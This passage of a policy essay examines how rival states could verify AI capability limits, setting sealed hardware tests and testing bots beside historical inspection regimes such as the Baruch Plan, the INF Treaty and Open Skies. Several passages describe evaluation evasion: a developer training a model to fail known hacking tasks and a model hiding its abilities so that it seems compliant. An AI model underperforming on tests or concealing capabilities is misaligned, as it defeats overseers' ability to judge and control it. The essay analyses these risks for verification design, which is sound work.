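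A state that hands over a model's weights reveals nearly everything about that model, and its rival can also distill the model because there is no cap on queries. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of AI laboratories, and note that owning them directly brings economic and perhaps strategic benefits. The weights don't include the training data or the training method, so the rival might still struggle to build the next model. But it would have the current one permanently, because no one can force another government to delete its copy.

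A host could give visitors access to a model's weights without giving them a copy, by letting them retrain or examine the model on its own machines under supervision. The visitors would learn more than they could from queries, but the host would have to trust its guards and network security. An engineer who spent a week working with the model would probably also remember a good deal about how it was built.

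The visitor also has secrets to lose, and not only its elicitation methods. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous biological knowledge. A hacking test built around a particular control system reveals to the host which system the visitor has been studying.

A host that watches the tests can also make later ones useless. Harack warns that a host that knows the details in advance can "teach to the test", producing a model that passes but defeats the test's purpose. Suppose a developer has seen 200 hacking tasks and trains its model to fail on anything similar. The model will then pass every later test that uses such tasks, and a government can still use it to break into networks. The visitor would need new tasks for every visit. Writing them takes experts, who are scarce, and the trailing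 state presumably has fewer of them.

| Kind of access | What the visitor can take | What the host can take |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on the host's machines | Outputs to train on, working attacks, hints about design | The tasks and the elicitation methods |
| Supervised work on the weights | All that, plus knowledge of the design | The tasks, the methods and any retraining techniques |
| A copy of the weights | The whole model, permanently | Almost nothing, if the visitor tests at home |
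| A sealed test that reports pass or fail | One verdict | Almost nothing, if the seal holds |

### Tests that hide both the model and the questions

The option in the last row would remove most of the trade-off. If a test revealed only its verdict, there would be no upper limit on access, and by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning the two states could always reach a deal. Several researchers have worked out how to run such a test, and chip companies already sell hardware that performs part of it.

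The feature, called Confidential Computing, creates a protected area on a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. Baker and colleagues describe how two parties could use it. The host encrypts its model and the visitor encrypts its tests. After both have read the code of a particular program, each gives its key only to that program on one particular chip. The chip decrypts everything inside the protected area, runs the tests and reports the result with a digital signature, which shows that the result came from the agreed program.

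The host can't read the questions, so it has to be sure that they aren't designed to extract the model piece by piece. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the program report only "pass" or "fail", so that the visitor could extract very little information. The program could also let the tests run the model without letting them read individual weights. Alternatively, the visitor could show the host more of its tests, but that would make it easier for the host to cheat.

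Scher and Thiergart add a check that the visitor has tested the right model. During the test, the chip computes and signs a code like the one in Dong's proposal, and chips that later run the model for real users do the same. If the codes match, the model in use is the one that passed. This goes further than registering a model when training ends, because it would also catch a developer that tested one version and deployed another. It can't catch a model running on undeclared chips.

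A version of this already works between parties that trust each other. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a demonstration in which each side inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks AI companies and government testers could use the approach at scale today. But the method doesn't guarantee access. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the same institute before release.

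According to Harack, current Confidential Computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but its designers didn't build it to withstand the United States or China, and relying on it against either could be foolhardy. The distinction between commercial models and state secrets has since become less clear. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 as a commercial product, but the US government spent part of June treating it as something close to a weapon.

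### Why the hardware isn't ready

Scher and Thiergart considered secure testing nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but weren't sure that existing chips could deliver it. When they wrote in November 2024, the security feature on Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, while the largest models need many. Harack reports that the newest generations of chips increasingly support it, so that obstacle may be shrinking. A more serious obstacle is that Nvidia didn't design the feature to resist advanced physical attacks. In a test between rivals, the country that houses the machine can open it and probe it for as long as it likes. If the flaws in current hardware can't be fixed, Scher and Thiergart think rivals could need several years to become highly confident in even a simple sealed test.

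Baker and colleagues are more critical of the record so far. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in this kind of technology from Intel and AMD. Chip companies rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and they have a commercial reason to favor speed, since security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. Engineers usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip is made.

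Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That estimate is relevant to agreements that would monitor every large data center. Cost is a much weaker objection to a testing agreement, which needs secure chips only where the tests happen.

The supply chain is a bigger problem, and it affects the two states unequally. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips. A Chinese official asked to load an unreleased model onto one would wonder whether the designers had left a hidden way in. An American official would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei, which has implemented or announced its own version of Confidential Computing, according to Baker and colleagues. Each side could examine the other's designs and scan finished chips to see whether they match, but nobody has yet shown this works well enough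 for chips this complicated.

Baker and colleagues therefore also describe an arrangement that depends less on the chip. The visitor supplies, guards and operates a small group of computers. The host controls the building around them, blocks radio signals with metal shielding, monitors the one cable that leads out and searches people as they leave. The visitor can trust the result because it owns the computers, and the host can trust that its weights will stay inside because it controls the building and the guards who search people. Bribery could still defeat this arrangement, but Baker and colleagues point out that developers already face that risk in their own data centers.

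For a Chinese test of Mythos, this would mean running American weights on Chinese computers inside an American building. Anthropic's engineers would have to get the model running well on unfamiliar chips, because running it badly may lower its score. China couldn't take the computers back afterwards, since they might still hold part of the model, so the two sides would probably have to destroy them together. This is awkward and expensive, but much more achievable than a perfect chip.

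### What a sealed test would miss

None of these arrangements improves the test itself. Scher and Thiergart regard security as a fairly narrow engineering problem and elicitation as a long scientific one. They warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have elicited the full capabilities of a sufficiently advanced model.

Sealing a test would stop the leaks but leave the imbalance in testing skill. It may even make the test less effective, because a fixed program can't adapt as good testers do. In the earlier example, a fixed test that caught half of all violations would satisfy the leading state, which needs only 27%, but wouldn't give the trailing state, which needs 68%, enough assurance to sign.

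People could go inside the sealed site and test by hand, but they would remember what they saw. Harack notes that both sides can check that a program stores and sends nothing extra, but that no such check exists for a human inspector.

Scher and Thiergart suggest building an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would run experiments on the model, retrain it if necessary, and report only a conclusion. The bot could adapt as a person does, and its memory could be erased afterward. A good enough bot could also supply the skill that the trailing state's own testers lack. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that AI systems able to do such sensitive work might be one to four years away, and warned that models capable enough for a task might not be trustworthy enough.

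Two rivals would have particular trouble agreeing on who should build the testing bot. The leading state could make the better bot, but China would then have to trust an American AI system's reports on American models. China could build its own, but it would probably miss more. If they built one together, the American engineers would have to put their best elicitation methods into software that their Chinese colleagues could read.

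## When imbalance blocked inspection in arms control

Governments argued about unequal inspection long before AI became a concern. Many of those disputes ended without any inspection, but imbalance wasn't always the reason. Sometimes one side was hiding its cheating, or the two sides were too hostile to accept any arrangement. A rough way to tell whether imbalance was the cause is to ask whether the deal would still have failed if both sides had been equally strong.

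### Empty cupboards between the wars

After the First World War the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, but they never agreed to limit their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much inspection each limit would have required. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were much harder to check from outside, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

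Inspection was probably feasible. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials both thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspection in any wider deal because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know.

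Britain worried most about what inspections would reveal to France, even though the two countries were friendly. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and British ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. The United States was more worried about Japan, a rival. It thought inspections would teach Japan too much about the defenses of the Philippines, then an American territory, and that the United States would lose more from what it revealed than it gained from what it learned.

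Imbalance explains both refusals, but it's less clear that it caused disarmament to fail. Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance for the failure of the wider talks, but the main disarmament conference was also stuck on Germany's demand for equal treatment, and Hitler withdrew Germany from it in October 1933. Even a well-armed Britain could hardly have persuaded him to accept permanent inspectors.

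### Giving up the bomb last

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented the American terms at the United Nations on June 14 in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. Once the authority was working and punishments for cheating were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones, and hand over its know-how. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

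The Soviet Union objected to the order of the plan's steps. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and required nothing comparable from the United States at that stage. If the process then broke down, the United States would know where the Soviet uranium was and would still have its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

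The Soviet Union had reason to keep the locations of its nuclear sites secret. Some American generals and columnists wanted to destroy its nuclear program by force, and the military held back partly because it didn't know where to aim. Inspectors would have learned the locations. The United States, though ahead, also had a secret to protect, since it would not have wanted Stalin to know that it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947.

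Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would work out how to check compliance afterwards, and the veto would stay. According to *Verification* (Krass, 1985), the Americans saw a promise to disarm without controls as an empty gesture, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as spying. Each government had proposed the order that was safer for itself. That December the UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

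Equal nuclear capability probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. He approved adding inspection to the Soviet proposals in November 1946, but only after the Americans had attacked them for lacking any provision for control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials didn't want to give up theirs either, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. The imbalance made it hard to find an order of steps that was safe for both sides, and hostility kept both from trying very hard to find one.

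A staged agreement on AI testing could face the same objection. If Chinese developers had to open their secret models in the first stage and American developers opened theirs in the third, Beijing would ask what it would be left with if Washington quit after the second. Each stage would need to be worth having even if the next one never happened.

Baruch also saw that inspectors need skill. He wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear research because it might otherwise fail to recognize misuse. But in 1946 most of the leading experts on atomic bombs worked for the United States. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that any such body would probably be American in practice.

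### What the CIA expected each side to learn

In 1951 the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined which superpower would gain more from mutual inspection. Under the plan it considered, each would declare all its forces and weapons in phases and let the other check the declarations.

The CIA expected the United States to learn more at first. Because America was an open society, the Soviet Union already knew a great deal about it, while Americans knew so little about the Soviet Union that even dull facts would be valuable. The CIA expected the advantage to shift to the Soviet side in later phases, as inspectors reached more sensitive subjects. Coe and Vaynman quote its view that detailed inspection of atomic research would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily".

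Which side gained more from inspection therefore depended on whether poor intelligence or poor technology mattered more. The side with poorer intelligence gains from almost any inspection, while the side with poorer technology gains from a detailed one. The United States would gain less early on from inspecting AI than it stood to gain from arms inspection in 1951, because it can already download many of China's best models. It would still learn a lot from seeing the secret ones.

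As a remedy, the CIA proposed keeping research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons out of the inspections. Inspectors would count weapons and note their types and sizes but wouldn't examine how well the weapons performed. Both countries would carry out each step at the same time. The CIA admitted that these limits would reduce what the United States learned and doubted that the rules would hold in practice.

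This remedy would work for a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, but not for a limit on what a model can do, because the purpose of the test is to measure performance.

The estimate also began with the claim that the Soviet Union would enter any such agreement in bad faith. That belief makes an imbalance matter more. A government that is sure its rival will cheat and hide the evidence expects little assurance from inspection, so it is left comparing which side would reveal more information.

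In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed a phased census at the United Nations, but no census took place. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, said he had hardly slept that night for laughing. Four years later President Eisenhower suggested that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. Krass notes that the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but not a good enough list of targets. Aerial photographs could have calmed American fears of a surprise attack, but they could also have made an American attack easier. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, as many people believe Eisenhower's officials had expected.

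In the early 1980s, during the failed first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, American officials called for inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves.

### Visits to Russia's germ laboratories

Biology is a closer match for AI than missiles or bombers are. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector often can't tell from the equipment what a laboratory is doing. Private companies hold many of the most valuable secrets, which can be very easy to steal. A drug company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and a visitor who leaves with a few living cells can grow an unlimited supply. Someone who steals a copy of an AI model's weights can likewise make more copies.

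The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but set up no inspectorate. President Nixon had already ended the American weapons program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own program into the largest in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned how big it was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

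Britain and the United States complained privately, and the two sides arranged an exchange of visits. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research. At an institute in Siberia, an employee told the British microbiologist David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, which they weren't supposed to have. Inspectors following a fixed checklist would probably have missed that, and a fixed program can also miss what a good tester would notice.

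Soviet experts toured four American sites that December. One of them was Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that the trip convinced him the Americans had stopped making germ weapons, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying the opposite. Even accurate findings may not reassure the inspectors' own government if it prefers a different conclusion.

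In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued despite the treaty and ordered it closed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on much more thorough visits. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as it respected commercial secrets. Russia would open its sites first, and comparable visits to Britain and the United States would follow. Reciprocal visits to military laboratories would come later.

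British and American teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the West, including some owned by the American drug company Pfizer. One was a plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax. Pfizer had taken it over after the war to make antibiotics. The company had broken no treaty, but it had to let a foreign government's experts look around because of the Army's wartime plans for the plant. The experience helped turn American drug companies against routine visits.

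The arrangement then broke down over the military laboratories. Russia wouldn't open the ones that most worried Western governments, and it insisted on strict reciprocity in working out the rules. The talks petered out in the mid-1990s without any visits to Russian military sites.

This failure was mostly due to cheating. Russia had inherited an illegal program, and its generals evidently didn't want outsiders to see what was left of it. Equal rights helped them keep inspectors away, because they could answer every demand for access with an equal demand, however different the reasons for suspicion were. The West was far ahead in commercial biotechnology, so it had more to lose from the return visits, but that imbalance doesn't explain why the Russian laboratories stayed closed.

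### The protocol that Washington rejected

While those talks were failing, a much larger group of countries was trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention itself. Negotiations began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The draft would have required countries to declare their main biodefense programs and certain laboratories and production plants. Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites at random, with about two weeks' notice, and the host would decide how much they saw. Inspectors could also investigate suspected violations.

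On July 25, 2001, American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol, and that no rewording would change that. He argued that it wouldn't catch countries that cheated, and that it would put American biodefense work and companies' confidential information at risk.

These complaints are compatible because they reflect the two sides of the transparency–security trade-off. A visit short enough to protect a drug company's secrets could easily miss a hidden weapons program.

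The imbalance mattered more here than in any of the earlier cases. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and its largest biodefense program, so it had the most to expose under equal rules. Its officials also expected to learn little from visits to the countries they suspected, since a country that was cheating could remove the evidence in two weeks or not declare the site.

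Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, of the Federation of American Scientists, argued that American negotiators had spent years weakening the inspections that their government then rejected as too weak. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that hosts could cover equipment, refuse to give samples and keep visitors out of particular rooms. Britain had tried practice inspections at industrial sites and concluded that companies could protect their secrets with these measures. Drug companies already let government regulators into their plants, although those regulators don't usually work for a rival state.

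The most telling reply to the trade-secrets objection was that Britain, Germany and Switzerland all had large drug industries, yet their governments were willing to go ahead. If the draft had been ruinous for trade secrets, they should have been alarmed too. This suggests that secret biodefense work mattered a lot in Washington.

Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed some of that work. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it, without live germs, to see how well it worked. A Pentagon team had built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. Military intelligence was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might resist the American vaccine. Officials said all of this was defensive, and it may well have been. But from outside it looked much like the start of a weapons program, and the United States would have been very suspicious of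 a foreign government doing the same things in secret. Critics replied that this was a good reason to declare such projects.

Tests of a model's hacking ability can look just as threatening to a rival. The United States has a classified hacking benchmark, which is the sort of work it refused to open to inspection in 2001.

The American complaint about weak inspections had some independent support. The Henry L. Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, asked experts from industry and research to examine the draft, and they doubted that such small teams would find much on such short visits. But the experts wanted stronger inspections that had first been tried out in practice. The American government wasn't asking for those, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

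Nobody has shown that the United States rejected the protocol to hide a weapons program, so cheating is a poor explanation. Hostility toward a particular rival doesn't explain much either, since close allies disagreed with the United States about the protocol. The Bush administration disliked arms control treaties in general, and a different president might have kept negotiating. But the Clinton administration had also been lukewarm about visits, under pressure from the same companies and agencies. The leading American AI companies are far more important to the economy than Pfizer was in 2001, and their secrets are at least as easy to copy.

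### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The United Nations inspections in Iraq, which began in 1991, were one-sided. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council made it accept inspectors who would find and destroy its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The inspectors worked for a special commission, UNSCOM, rather than for any one country. In principle, a body like this could test two rivals' AI models and report only whether they were within an agreed limit.

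At first the problem was that Iraq cheated, concealing parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years. Inspectors found that it had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August after a family quarrel, which brought out much more, including that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery to the luck of this defection, which gives the inspectors too little credit for what they had already found.

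American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam did this to protect himself. The United States was encouraging coups against him, and the CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. The sites inspectors most needed to see were also the ones an assassin would most want to know about. Saddam lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had hidden the weapons programs was also responsible for protecting him.

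Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly read the obstruction as proof that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is probably too optimistic, because Congress had made removing Saddam official American policy in 1998, and a clean inspection report wouldn't have changed Washington's view of him. Hostility was the main reason inspections failed in Iraq. The imbalance of power mainly meant that one side could exploit the inspections and the other couldn't respond in kind.

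UNSCOM was easy to infiltrate because it depended on the governments that wanted information. It borrowed most of its experts from these governments, which kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it spy planes and eavesdropping equipment, which the United Nations didn't have. American newspapers reported the spying in early 1999, and the reports ruined UNSCOM's reputation.

The United Nations learned from this when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which hired and paid its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but said he would give them nothing in return. His teams carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its programs, but the United States invaded anyway. The new rules made the inspectors more independent but didn't ensure that the stronger state would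 believe their findings.

A neutral body for testing AI would face UNSCOM's staffing problem from the start. Many of the people best at drawing out what a model can do work for American companies or for the American and British governments. If the body borrowed them, Chinese officials would assume, with good precedent, that some were reporting home. If it hired them outright, as UNMOVIC did with its inspectors, it would have to match the pay at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would still be asking Beijing to trust people who had recently worked for its rivals.

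## When unequal parties agreed on inspection

Rivals have sometimes let each other's inspectors in even though one side was well ahead. They limited what inspectors could see, adjusted the number of inspections, gave everyone the same instruments, or compensated the side that stood to lose. Some of these methods would suit AI better than others, because a rival can copy an AI model and good testers want to keep their methods secret.

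### Narrower inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet missile that worried NATO most, the SS-20, traveled on a truck. Satellites couldn't count it reliably, so inspectors had to visit the sites in person.

American negotiators had talked about "anytime, anywhere" inspections since the early 1980s and were still asking for something similar in March 1987. Some supporters of the idea in Washington didn't want a treaty, and The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls their position deliberately unrealistic. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified documents, he was willing to go further than the Americans.

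American officials then had to consider having Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Time magazine reported in 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal because they feared Moscow would agree to it. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviets "tramping through a Martin-Marietta missile facility drove our people up the wall". *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a study Baker, Hart and Doherty wrote for the Pentagon several years earlier, had warned that inspections intrusive enough to be really useful might be unacceptable to the United States and its allies. In late August 1987 the United States eased its demands.

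The final treaty was much narrower. Inspectors could visit only listed sites and look only for the missiles the treaty covered. The treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the five after that. Each side could also keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one plant, the Americans at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah.

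Votkinsk was harder to inspect because the plant had stopped assembling SS-20s but still assembled a legal long-range missile, the SS-25. Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, says in *The INF Treaty* that the second stages of the two missiles were within six inches of being identical. He worried that the Soviets might slip an SS-20 out inside a casing made to look like an SS-25. The Americans installed cameras, sensors in the ground and an infrared device that measured the outline of everything leaving the plant. They could have a canister opened for inspection eight times a year, and they were about to ship in an X-ray machine. Coe and Vaynman think the treaty became possible partly because the United States had found a way to recognize a banned missile without learning the technical details of a permitted one. But in March 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out of Votkinsk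 without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides were still arguing about how the machine should work.

The Soviets also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where an inspector would see only sealed canisters. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they emitted different neutron patterns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and that its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Later teams compared each canister's reading with those benchmarks. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of its reading.

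The treaty gave the two sides the same rights, but they had very different amounts to inspect and destroy:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| Sites open to inspection, including those in allied countries | 117 | 32 |
| Short-notice inspections allowed each year, 1988–91 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest share of sites those inspections could reach in a year | 17% | 63% |
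| Plants with permanent foreign inspectors | 1 | 1 |

Equal quotas gave Soviet inspectors much better coverage. The United States could accept this because other inspections depended on how many sites and missiles each side had. Inspectors checked every listed site at the start, except the missile factories, and watched the other side destroy its missiles. When Lajoie described the work, 87 Americans were inspecting in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviets were at American bases.

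Gorbachev accepted the lopsided cuts because the American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet targets within minutes, while the Soviet missiles he gave up couldn't reach most of the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who later negotiated a nuclear treaty with Russia, draws the general lesson. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, writes that an outcome needn't be symmetrical as long as each side sees a gain for its own security. An AI agreement could use the same principle. Beijing seems most afraid of models like Mythos, and many in Washington worry about powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. Limits on both might look uneven on paper and still suit both governments. (This trade is an illustration.)

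The neutron detector is close to what AI negotiators would want. It was used to answer one question, both sides recorded the same data, and understanding how it worked didn't help the Soviets build better missiles. The sealed tests described earlier are an attempt at something similar. But a model's score depends heavily on who runs the test, which hardly matters for a neutron count.

The nature of missiles also made the INF inspectors' job easier. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, defended the treaty a week after the signing, in a speech reproduced with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. He said that only inspections anytime and anywhere offered any hope of ruling that out, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was "not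 in our own interests". But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little military use, because the Soviets couldn't test them, train troops to fire them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing.

That argument fails for AI. A government can test a hidden model and train hackers to use it out of sight in a single building, so it can immediately use any model that inspectors miss.

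Destroying a model is also much less convincing than destroying a missile. American inspectors watched the Soviets destroy missiles one at a time. If China deleted a model in front of American inspectors, it could still have a copy on another drive.

The INF Treaty's short-notice inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty every year from 2014 to 2018. Russia denied it. By then neither side had the right to inspect, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The narrow inspections seem to have worked while they lasted, but they covered a stock of old missiles that was shrinking to zero. Inspections under an AI agreement would have to continue for as long as both countries kept building models.

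### Inspections in proportion

In 1990 the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It set equal ceilings for the two groups, including 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft each, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). The Warsaw Pact started with more tanks, so it had to cut more.

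The treaty didn't require every country to accept the same number of inspections, though. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the number depended on how many "objects of verification" a country had. These were mostly regiments, air units, storage sites and airfields that held weapons limited by the treaty. In the first 120 days, each country had to accept inspections equal to 20% of its objects. The figure fell to 10% a year while countries made their cuts, went back to 20% for another 120 days to check the results, and then settled at 15% a year.

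A country with 400 objects would therefore have to accept 60 inspections a year in the final phase, and a country with 20 objects would have to accept three. If each country had instead accepted 20 inspections a year, as under the INF Treaty, inspectors could have reached 5% of the larger country's objects and all of the smaller country's.

The drafters also considered how countries might abuse the quotas. Inspections by a country's allies counted toward its quota, so allies could have used it up with lenient inspections. To prevent that, no country could inspect another member of its own group more than five times a year. No country had to accept more than half its quota from any one other country, which kept a single rival from dominating the inspections. Every country had to accept at least one inspection a year, however small its army.

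Hosts could declare something a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access to it. British law includes the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, which let a host cover sensitive equipment in certain armored vehicles while inspectors look in from outside to see whether each vehicle could carry an infantry squad.

Proportional quotas are easy to copy for AI, and the earlier example in which each state tests half of the other's strongest models is one. But the CFE quotas were annual, which suits an army better than an AI company. A tank regiment may stay in the same barracks for decades, so an inspector who misses it this year can inspect it later. At 15% a year, a model that its owner replaces after six months has only about a 7% or 8% chance of ever being tested. An AI quota would therefore have to apply to each new model.

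Covering the sensitive parts would also work much less well for AI models than for tanks. Inspectors can still recognize a tank under a sheet, but a model that hides its abilities will seem to comply.

Counting rules cover only what a treaty includes. CFE applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, and before signing it the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles to the far side of the Urals. NATO protested, but the equipment was outside the area that inspectors could visit. A developer could do much the same in an afternoon by moving its best model to a data center in a country that hadn't signed the agreement.

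### The same instruments for everyone

The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, revived Eisenhower's idea of letting rivals photograph each other from the air. This time it succeeded, partly because the drafters limited the cameras' resolution. Ordinary photographs could show details no smaller than about 30 centimeters across, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank closely. Equipment had to be commercially available to all members. The host could examine the aircraft and its sensors before a flight, or insist that the visitors use a plane the host supplied. Any member could buy copies of the pictures.

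The treaty text published by the Government of Canada also sets a "passive quota", the number of flights each country must accept a year. Big countries had higher quotas. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had a quota of two.

American spy satellites could already take better pictures than an Open Skies plane, so the United States gained little technical information from the flights. Its smaller allies had no such satellites, and the flights gave them photographs they could trust because they had helped collect them. Everyone could also discuss the same evidence without the United States revealing how well its satellites worked.

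The arrangement came under strain when the cameras improved. After Russia asked to switch from film to digital cameras, American military officials warned Congress in 2016 that the new equipment would help Russia collect more intelligence, even though it met the treaty's limit on image detail. The United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and Russia left the following year.

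Two states testing each other's AI could likewise agree on a standard kit, with the same prompts, software for running an agent and token budget for both sides. Neither side would reveal its private methods, because its testers wouldn't use them. Weaker testers would get about the same scores as stronger ones.

Deciding how good the kit has to be is harder than deciding how sharp a photograph must be to show a tank, because nobody knows how much elicitation is enough to show what a model can do. The states could avoid this problem by defining the limit as a score measured with the kit. Suppose they want to ban models that can pass 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and they expect the kit to miss about 15 points. They could ban any model that scores more than 35% with the kit. This rule would be clear and easy to check, but a model that scored 34% might do far better when its owner's best hackers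 used it, and the difference would grow as they improved their private methods. If the states updated the kit to catch up, each update would give the weaker side better tools. The Americans had a similar complaint about digital cameras.

A standard kit also makes cheating easier. Open Skies hosts knew at least three days ahead that a plane was coming, but three days is too short to hide an armored division. A developer with a copy of the kit can spend months training its model to do badly on the tasks. Keeping the tasks secret until the day of the test would help, if the two sides could agree on who writes them.

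China raised a closely related problem in the 1990s, during negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States wanted to be able to demand inspections based on evidence from its own satellites and sensors. China's were much weaker, so it couldn't collect such evidence itself or easily check American evidence. Its negotiators argued that relying on this evidence would be unfair and open to abuse. They wanted inspections to be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, and they suggested adding satellites to that network so that all members would have access to data that only a few could otherwise collect.

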